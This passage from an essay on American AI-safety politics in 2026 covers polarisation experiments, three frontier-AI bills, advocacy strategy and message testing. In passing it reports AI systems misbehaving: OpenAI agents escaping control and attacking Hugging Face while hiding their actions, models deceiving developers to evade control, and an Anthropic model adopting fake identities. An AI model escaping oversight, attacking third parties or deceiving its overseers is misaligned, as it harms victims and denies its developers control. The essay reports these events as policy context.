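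Other groups have joined forces across party lines because of what AI systems did. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Public Citizen, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and others wrote to the Senate's leaders about the summer's incidents with AI agents. They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent tests and freedom for states to go further, and wrote that the companies "cannot be trusted" to set the rules. This is a judgement about the companies themselves, but it rests on their record as well as their motives. Twelve days before the letter, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and that OpenAI officials had kept quiet about it for weeks (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

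### Party endorsements against stronger arguments

The best-known experiment on whether party conflict makes people reason worse concerns issues other than AI. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), the political scientists James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus asked Americans about oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children.

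On each issue, a control group gave its opinion without reading any arguments. Everyone else read a case for the policy and a case against it. Each case could be strong or weak, which made four combinations. The researchers also varied what people learned about the parties. Some learned nothing. Some read that the parties leaned in opposite directions but were not far apart, with members on both sides. Others read that the parties were far apart and that most members agreed with their own party. The number of conditions was therefore:

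(4 combinations of arguments × 3 descriptions of the parties + 1 control) × 2 issues = 26

Participants rated their support for the policy and the strength of the arguments from 1 to 7. When they read that the parties were far apart, they moved towards their own party's position even if the other side had the stronger argument, and they rated their own side's argument more highly. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, which Druckman co-wrote, stress that this happened only in the polarised conditions. The original study also found that polarisation made people more confident in their opinions, although the arguments influenced them less.

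The smallest condition had 44 participants. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which is plausible for a seven-point scale, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size would be:

1.96 × 1.7 × √(2 ÷ 44) ≈ 0.7 points

The experiment can therefore show a broad pattern better than the exact size of the effect in any one condition.

The result for the milder description of the parties is encouraging for AI. In late 2026 both parties had prominent members on each side of most AI questions, much like the parties in that description. If the result carries over, a good argument about AI can still persuade voters, but they will become harder to persuade if each party unites behind one position. Data centres may be the first test, since Democratic politicians are moving towards a common position on them.

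Other parts of the experiment are harder to apply to the AI debate. It classed an argument as "strong" if people in an earlier test had found it convincing, whether or not it was true. Drilling and immigration were familiar subjects with known party positions, whereas many voters could not say where their party stands on frontier AI. The participants were ordinary citizens answering once, while legislators have staff, donors and months to read a bill, so we can't infer from the experiment whether party conflict makes Congress write worse laws.

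In 2014 Toby Bolsen and colleagues asked people about an energy law passed in 2007. People who expected to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's view, while those who expected to justify their opinion answered much like the control group. Reminders of party identity may therefore account for some of the harm party politics does to the safety debate. Much of the AI-funded campaign advertising in 2026 contained such reminders, praising or attacking candidates over Trump without discussing AI policy.

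*Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017), by Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra, argues that news about a bitterly divided public can instead lead readers to moderate their own positions, because they dislike what they see, though they also grow more hostile to the other party. Levendusky and Malhotra described divided citizens, while Druckman and his colleagues described divided politicians and told people which side their party was on. Both results could hold for AI. Reports of a divided public might make voters more moderate, while clear signals from party leaders might polarise them.

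### What opponents on AI risk disagree about

If opponents mainly disagreed about values, better evidence would do little to bring them together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined whether they do, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which researchers, executives and critics discuss AI at length. Their software used two language models to break each guest's case into premises, including unstated ones, and a third to combine the results. It sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values.

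The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the pair settled every other one. To see which kinds of premise caused unusual trouble, they compared each kind's share of the root disagreements with its share of everything the pair had argued:

| Kind of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
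|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people overstate the danger, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

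Values mattered more in a debate about work. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they differed over what is owed to those harmed by a change that benefits people on average. Left and right have long argued about that. In debates about companionship, opponents often disagreed about what counts as a real human connection, although the sample was too small to show that values and definitions played an unusually large part.

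These results suggest that evidence could still narrow the dispute about catastrophe. Koçak and colleagues warn that party politics could prevent this by turning disagreements about forecasts into conflicts of identity, but their study did not test the warning. It did not compare Democrats with Republicans, and its speakers were mostly experts invited by one podcast host. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which suggests the extraction was reliable, but their review did not cover how the models then sorted the disagreements. The study also covers risks more than remedies, and LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether the state should own OpenAI.

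### Do the remedies fit, and can anyone enforce them?

Some of the most popular remedies are poorly suited to reducing catastrophic risk. A halt on data centres leaves existing models running, and Sanders's ban on superintelligence is drawn too broadly, covering any characteristic that "could lead to" it. Politicians have a reason to prefer campaigning against data centres, because voters see the buildings and pay the electricity bills.

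There were also narrower proposals. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI research. In response, a bill from the Office of Rep. Whitesides would direct the government's AI testing centre to track how far AI systems can develop their successors without human help. A limit on automated research would be hard to enforce without such measurements, though tracking alone would not slow the research.

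Definitions have improved in some drafts and worsened in others. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws of California and New York with Obernolte and Trahan's federal draft of June 2026. The draft dropped the states' condition that a catastrophe must come from a single incident, so a series of smaller attacks could count as one. It also let a near miss count as a critical safety incident, without requiring injury or damage. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade control. The state laws include such cases, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to hide what they were doing.

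In July the same two sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and bases the heavier duties on how much a company and its affiliates spent on AI development over three years. Unlike California's revenue threshold, this spending test would cover a lab that spends heavily but has nothing to sell.

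### What happened to the AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration launched the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and develop ways to evaluate them. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Kraus notes that the renamed centre would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An agency that both tests companies' models and defends those companies against foreign regulators has a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

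Britain made a similar change under a Labour government a few months earlier. Its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. This weakens the case that the American change was simply Republican hostility to a Democratic project. But Britain may have wanted to please Washington, and both governments may have thought "security" would be easier to defend. The British institute kept testing models, and in 2026 it reported that one of Anthropic's models had adopted multiple fake identities.

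The American centre also survived a change of government, and it became more important after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials, but its experts are still not protected from the president. The June draft would have written the centre into law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That text came from an older bill with support in both parties. A president could not then have abolished the centre by order, but a director who depends on the commerce secretary is not very independent. In October the White House also set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

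### Three federal bills

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three members of the House had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

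| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Scope | Frontier models, defined in July as above 10²⁶ training operations | Advanced models, before release | Frontier models, before internal or external use |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
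| Main rule | No binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Automated AI research | Names it as a source of catastrophic risk | No direct limit | Regulator can limit the pace and require human oversight |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside OpenAI, because it would require tests before a company uses a model internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could seek damages. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

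The regulator's most ambitious power would also be the hardest to use. It could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or the inputs to their development. An inspector can count chips and calculations, but there is no agreed unit of ability, and a company could dispute any score. A person could also approve a thousand changes an hour with little real oversight, so "meaningful" human oversight would need a definition too.

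Hashim and colleagues rank the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The emergency powers would start almost at once, while most other measures would wait 18 months. If the largest AI site's computing power went on doubling every seven months, it would grow nearly sixfold in that time:

2^(18 ÷ 7) ≈ 5.9

Their ranking mostly rewards strictness, so someone who fears slow licensing might reverse it. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the July version of FRONTIER "unusually promising", although that version would have overridden some state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, like Bullock, objected to the June draft's pre-emption. According to ArcaMax, he praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". These reviewers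 judged a bill's terms rather than its sponsor's party.

The tests could still fail for lack of staff. Criticising an earlier plan for pre-release checks, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that such a rule is effective only to the extent that the testing centre has the people and tools to keep up. It also suggested that, with only about five frontier labs, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That supports the SAFE AI Act's approach, if Congress pays for it. In the 2021 survey, Republican state legislators were far less willing than Democrats to expand government AI expertise, so the parties could disagree over funding even if they agree on the bill.

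### Did political attention produce better proposals?

The case that it did is fairly strong. In 2023 and 2024, when AI was less of a party issue, both chambers explored legislation, but Congress passed no general law on frontier AI. In 2025 it debated banning state laws without replacing them with federal ones. By December 2026 it had three bills that would let the government block a model. Hashim and colleagues say that in the last few months politicians have gone from vague statements to bill text that addresses the risks.

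Some of the movement also crossed party lines. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for much AI legislation, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Schiff's licensing plan would in effect write into law what a Republican administration was already doing informally. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, backed outside checks on companies' work and wanted to leave room for her state's rules.

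The FRONTIER Act lost its Republican sponsors as it changed. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors of the July bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Trahan revised it in November, after the Democrats' victory, to protect stronger state laws and to name recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. In December, Obernolte was still talking to her but had not signed on to the new version. Safety advocates got better terms, but the bill became less likely to win the Republican votes it would need in the Senate.

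Events may also have mattered more than politics. Mythos appeared in April, the Hugging Face attack became public in July, and evidence that AI was speeding up AI research followed in the autumn. Any of these could have prompted new bills without an election. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that FRONTIER went from a 269-page draft to an introduced bill in only seven weeks. That happened before the autumn campaign, in which politicians talked far more about electricity than about models that escape control.

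Introducing a bill is also much easier than passing one, because even a bill with support from both parties needs congressional leaders to schedule a vote. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

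### The position that neither party offers

Looking only at bills misses ideas that nobody has proposed as legislation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the debate omits a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on those abilities.

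They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, and on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform institutions, and they think the most neglected defence is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

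The position fits badly into American party politics. Senator Sanders wants to forbid superintelligence and Trump wants to reach it before China, so both treat it as the event that matters most. A politician who wants better-defended hospitals and power grids, and courts that can handle large numbers of AI-written claims, has no villain to blame and no race to win. These measures would be useful whichever forecast turned out to be right.

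The argument is weaker where harm doesn't depend on organisations adopting AI. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for example, didn't require Hugging Face to change how it worked. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could reply that better defences would have limited the damage, which is true, but not every target can defend itself against a much stronger system. Calling resilience "missing" is also a little too strong. Hardly anyone campaigns on it, but it is present in policy, since Trump's June order on reviewing models is partly meant to help critical infrastructure prepare.

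### Lobbying, China and the retreat abroad

Company lobbying is another plausible cause of weak policy. Most large AI companies opposed strict state bills and asked for pre-emption, whichever party was in charge. Even Anthropic, which had a better record of supporting rules, circulated a draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make a dangerous release even harder to stop legally. The draft put the company on the defensive, according to Gold (2026) in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. The bills that followed were stronger. Lobbying clearly pushed towards weaker law, but this attempt seems to have failed.

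Competition with China affects both parties. In late 2024, before Trump returned to office, a bipartisan commission recommended that Congress start a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that surpasses people at every task. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, an influential Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". A president of either party would have felt that pressure, but the Biden administration had responded to it with chip export controls while also leading international talks on safety.

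Other democracies retreated too. Kraus notes that a 2025 statement on AI by the G7, a group of large rich democracies, did not contain the word "safety". That year the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability, Sweden's prime minister wanted to pause the rollout of the EU's AI Act, and Britain kept delaying its own legislation.

France is the most useful case because it changed course before Trump's re-election. It proposed that the AI Act cover general-purpose models, then about 18 months later, in late 2023, joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In the meantime, ChatGPT had appeared and the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister, warned that the act could "kill Mistral". France's government was centrist, Germany's was led by the centre-left and Italy's by the right, so their shared position looks more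 like protection of national industry than party ideology.

However, these countries are an imperfect comparison with the United States, because some of their retreat may be a result of American politics. Kraus considers the Trump administration's influence the chief cause of the wider shift. The retreat was also incomplete. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds an emerging consensus, despite the change in political mood, that frontier companies should publish and follow safety frameworks.

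### Which causal claims go too far

The evidence doesn't show that party conflict caused weak AI policy. Congress passed no frontier law when the issue was less partisan, and governments with different party systems weakened or delayed their own rules. The evidence also doesn't show that political attention produced the stronger bills, because the security failures of 2026 could have caused both. The polls don't establish that Americans now judge arguments about AI worse than they did five years ago, because they measure opinions rather than how people's responses to the same arguments change over time.

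Researchers could rerun the 2013 experiment with arguments about AI and with the parties' actual positions. Votes in the new Congress will provide a rougher test. In July, three Republicans sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which included outside audits and a power to suspend a model. If they vote against the same provisions in a Democratic bill, party loyalty will be a likely explanation, unless they disagree with the bill's new protection for state laws on policy grounds.

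## Should safety advocates avoid taking sides?

After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold at least 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Even if they all supported a safety bill, it might need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If President Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber, which could take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives:

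67 − 56 = 11

290 − 259 = 31

Advocates therefore need some support from both parties for at least two years, while the parties start to choose their positions. Ten days after the election, a Democratic group began work on how the party should answer voters' concerns about AI before 2028, according to WGAU's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Safety advocates disagree about whether to stay non-partisan, ally with whichever side is willing, or unite populists from both parties.

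### Staying non-partisan

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from an online forum, describes a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth. She posts constantly about zoning reform between television appearances. Her views on zoning may be right, but people start to wonder whether the asteroid is real.

The essay accepts that compute rules and treaties are political. It objects to "hobby politics", meaning public opinions on subjects the cause doesn't require advocates to address, such as immigration or the Middle East. It recommends that safety organisations endorse nobody, except perhaps on AI safety grounds, and that their most public figures keep their views on other causes private. It also recommends cultivating champions in both parties, because a universal message didn't protect climate campaigners.

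The best reason to avoid taking sides is that a party that made opposing safety rules part of its identity could block almost all of them. It could stop most new laws with 41 senators, and its next president could undo executive orders, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. Partisanship doesn't have to block every measure, though. Gun control has divided the parties for decades, yet most people in both want to keep guns from those under domestic-violence restraining orders.

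Non-partisanship can work only while politicians in both parties can still be persuaded. It also can't stop opponents from assigning advocates to a side. David Sacks, for example, labelled California's safety law "Woke AI".

It is also hard to tell which political disputes are part of AI safety and which are an advocate's personal causes. When the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, voters split sharply by party over whether a company should be able to set such limits. Commenting would have made an advocate seem partisan, but staying silent would have meant ignoring a dispute about who controls dangerous AI.

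### Allying with the willing side

One commenter on the essay argued that the left already wants to restrain AI, whereas the right talks about beating China mainly to justify a race. The commenter thought safety-minded people were so "allergic to the left" that many joined frontier labs and helped the race along, and that friends on the left might have made them warier of the profit motive.

Other advocates doubt that neutrality is possible. If AI changes nearly every part of life, careful wording will not keep it out of party politics. Technology investors have mostly sided with the right, so opposition will gather on the left. If safety advocates stay away, a movement that knows little about catastrophic risk could lead that opposition.

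This strategy works only if the left wants the same laws as safety advocates and holds power long enough to pass and defend them. The essay's author replied to the commenter that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, which is a poor basis for an alliance against its power. That objection is weaker now that Senator Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, but allies can still have different priorities. Representative Casar, his partner on that bill, told Transformer that voters' main worry was their own and their children's economic future (*A secret AI framework won't work*). A politician who thinks so might accept a weaker testing law in exchange for a jobs programme.

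The expectation that Democrats will support regulation can also lead to the opposite advice. If Democrats would support it anyway, an extra meeting with one achieves little, and advocates should spend their time on the party that is moving away from regulation. By September 2026 that party was the Republicans, whose voters worried much less than Democratic voters about the pace of AI.

Concentrating on Republicans fails if they are following Trump and advocates can't influence him. It also takes Democrats for granted, and if advocates neglect them, they may use their majority to tackle electricity bills rather than AI safety. In *The Flood*, Leicht complains that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, most with the same tactics, and wants money to go to candidates across the political spectrum. More varied groups could divide the work, with conservatives approaching Republicans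 and unions approaching Democrats, as long as none claimed to speak for everyone.

### Uniting populists from both parties

A populist coalition would appeal to voters of any party who distrust technology companies. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 36% of voters consider AI "a big threat" and another 35% find it concerning.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that concrete harms mobilise the public better than talk of catastrophe. It cites civil rights, climate and gun rights as evidence that campaigns can put an issue on the political agenda by making more people care about it. But climate and guns are now among the most partisan issues in America, so these examples also suggest that public attention can cause the division that safety advocates fear.

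*AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement* urges safety organisations to build coalitions and a grassroots movement, which almost none except the campaign group PauseAI had tried. It reports that little more than 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington against superintelligence, which suggests that grassroots support was still small.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that such a movement would probably do more harm than good. He expects politicians to associate serious researchers with protesters they regard as cranks. He also fears that voters who already support safety rules will be put off by "astroturf", a campaign that donors organise and present as spontaneous. He predicts that simple slogans and unworkable proposals will take over.

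Opposition to data centres supports only part of his case. Residents' anger is real, and their own petitions put most of the November measures on the ballot. But the halts they won do little to reduce frontier risk, which fits his prediction about proposals.

The coalition that defeated the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws shows that populists can work together to block a measure they all oppose. Passing a law would be harder because they would have to agree on its text, and Senators Sanders and Hawley want very different powers for the federal government even when they attack the same companies.

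### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence tested how far cross-party agreement could go. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published it on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

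Signatories from the right included Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. The best-known Democrat was Susan Rice, who held senior posts under Presidents Obama and Biden. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of seven former members of Congress from both parties. Former members can sign without worrying about their next primary or their party's leaders.

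The statement also let people sign for different reasons. It named concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction, according to Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*. Bannon could sign as an opponent of technofeudalism, and Geoffrey Hinton as a scientist worried about controlling AI.

The agreement has not led to a joint bill to ban superintelligence. The closest measure in Congress came eleven months later from Sanders and Casar, both on the left. In November 2026, Casar was still hoping that a shorter version would attract Republicans. Members of both parties have sponsored bills to test advanced models or shut down dangerous ones, but these don't prohibit superintelligence. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced theirs before the statement appeared.

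The statement didn't specify which systems would be forbidden, who would inspect them or who would go to prison, as a bill must. This made it easier to sign, especially for conservatives who dislike federal agencies. The statement may still have made a ban respectable enough to propose, though the security failures of 2026 are a more obvious cause. The institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training had even less effect, because Silicon Valley ignored it (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*, 2025).

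### Testing the message on conservatives and liberals

In July and August 2026, Engagious looked for an argument about AI that would persuade both sides. NPR's *5 takeaways from a year of listening to swing voters* (2026) describes Engagious as a messaging firm, and NPR is a partner in its monthly focus groups with swing voters. Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, in which conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned a dial to show how they reacted to each part of a script.

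According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), all four groups responded well to arguments in this order:

1. problems people already recognise, including lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy;
2. the escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face;
3. future catastrophes, caused by people using AI or by AI itself;
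4. specific remedies, such as government tests, incident reports, a kill switch and more local say over data centres.

In July, the script supported the warnings about catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. This was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For August, Engagious replaced them with the Hugging Face story. Most participants had not heard it, and many were horrified. They stopped treating the future risks as implausible.

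The July groups supported the proposed remedies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An advocate who wants compulsory testing may therefore not need to convince voters that extinction is likely. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

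Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. This is a little surprising because Nathan Sanders and Schneier think arguments about human dignity have limited political appeal.

The findings are useful for writing a speech but are weak evidence about the electorate. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or name a sponsor, so readers can't tell who paid for the research or what result the client wanted. If each group had ten people, one person changing their mind would move its result by ten percentage points. The firm changed several parts of the script between rounds, so the Hugging Face story may not be the only reason the results improved, and it doesn't report testing the same arguments in a different order.

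It also compared its safety script with a "techno-optimistic" one whose arguments it called weak. The technology industry would presumably write a stronger one. Participants heard the whole case without interruption, whereas a voter might hear only part of it, among advertisements about Trump.

### Using other people's grievances

Engagious started with current worries and used the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risk. That is honest if the speaker believes both messages. Most people who fear a future catastrophe can also sincerely object to chatbots that harm children, and experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that warnings about one don't reduce concern about the other.

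Electricity prices are a harder case. Suppose an advocate wants to slow AI and doesn't care about household bills, but tells a town meeting that bills are why she opposes a data centre. She could defend this by saying that every coalition contains mixed motives, and that a neighbour who wants lower bills loses nothing if she has another reason for helping him.

That defence works only if the campaign serves the neighbour. If the developer offers to pay for its own power plant, the neighbour may want to accept, while the safety advocate has a reason to persuade him to refuse. If she does, she is using his grievance against his interests. She is also tempted to exaggerate how much data centres add to household bills.

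Deception would be especially damaging to this movement because hardly anyone can check for themselves whether a frontier model might escape control, so most people have to rely on what others tell them. Voters can check their electricity bills, and those who catch an advocate misleading them about the bills would have good reason to doubt her about the model. Sacks would also have a better example of "fear-mongering" than any he has found so far.

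She could instead tell the meeting that she mainly worries about what the computers will be used for, and that she also supports the residents' demands about power. Some people would walk out, but those who stayed would know what they had joined.

### Do warnings and corrections work?

Even an honest campaign will meet opponents who exploit scientific uncertainty. Bolsen and Druckman studied how to respond in an experiment published in 2015. They defined politicisation as casting doubt on a scientific consensus by stressing the uncertainty that all science contains.

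The experiment covered 2,484 people and two technologies, fracking for gas and carbon nanotubes, which are tiny carbon structures with uses in energy. For each technology, the researchers randomly assigned people to six conditions and measured support on a scale from 1 to 7. Bolsen (2018), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, gives the averages:

| What people read | Fracking | Carbon nanotubes |
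|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Favourable scientific information | 5.93 | 6.06 |
| Politicised information | 2.02 | 2.40 |
| A warning, then politicised information | 5.56 | 5.39 |
| Politicised information, then a correction | 3.72 | 4.00 |
| The same correction, with encouragement to be accurate | 4.71 | 4.60 |

Scientific information raised support for fracking by 2.16 points over the control group. With a warning before the politicised information, support was still 1.79 points higher:

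(5.56 − 3.77) ÷ (5.93 − 3.77) ≈ 83%

The warning therefore preserved about 83% of the effect for fracking and 70% for nanotubes. A correction afterwards only returned support to roughly the control group's level, though it worked better when people were trying to be accurate.

The two researchers then tried the method on climate change, with 924 Democrats and Republicans, and it failed. Among less knowledgeable people in both parties, politicisation largely removed the effect that a message about the scientific consensus had on their belief in human-caused warming, and neither warnings nor corrections restored it. Among knowledgeable Republicans, the message had no significant effect even without politicisation.

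Other evidence is more mixed. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* found that warning people about misinformation in advance preserved up to two-thirds of a consensus message's effect. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that warnings about fake political news helped only briefly before partisan bias returned. Warnings seem to work best on subjects where people have no party loyalty to defend, and they may need repeating.

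For many voters, frontier AI is still closer to an unfamiliar subject like nanotubes than to a partisan one like climate change, so advocates have reason to issue warnings before the parties settle their positions. But there is no scientific consensus on how likely a catastrophe is, and some experts have serious reasons for doubting the danger, so a warning to distrust anyone who doubts it would itself mislead people. Advocates can more honestly use warnings to defend narrower facts, such as what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face or how a model performed in a published test.
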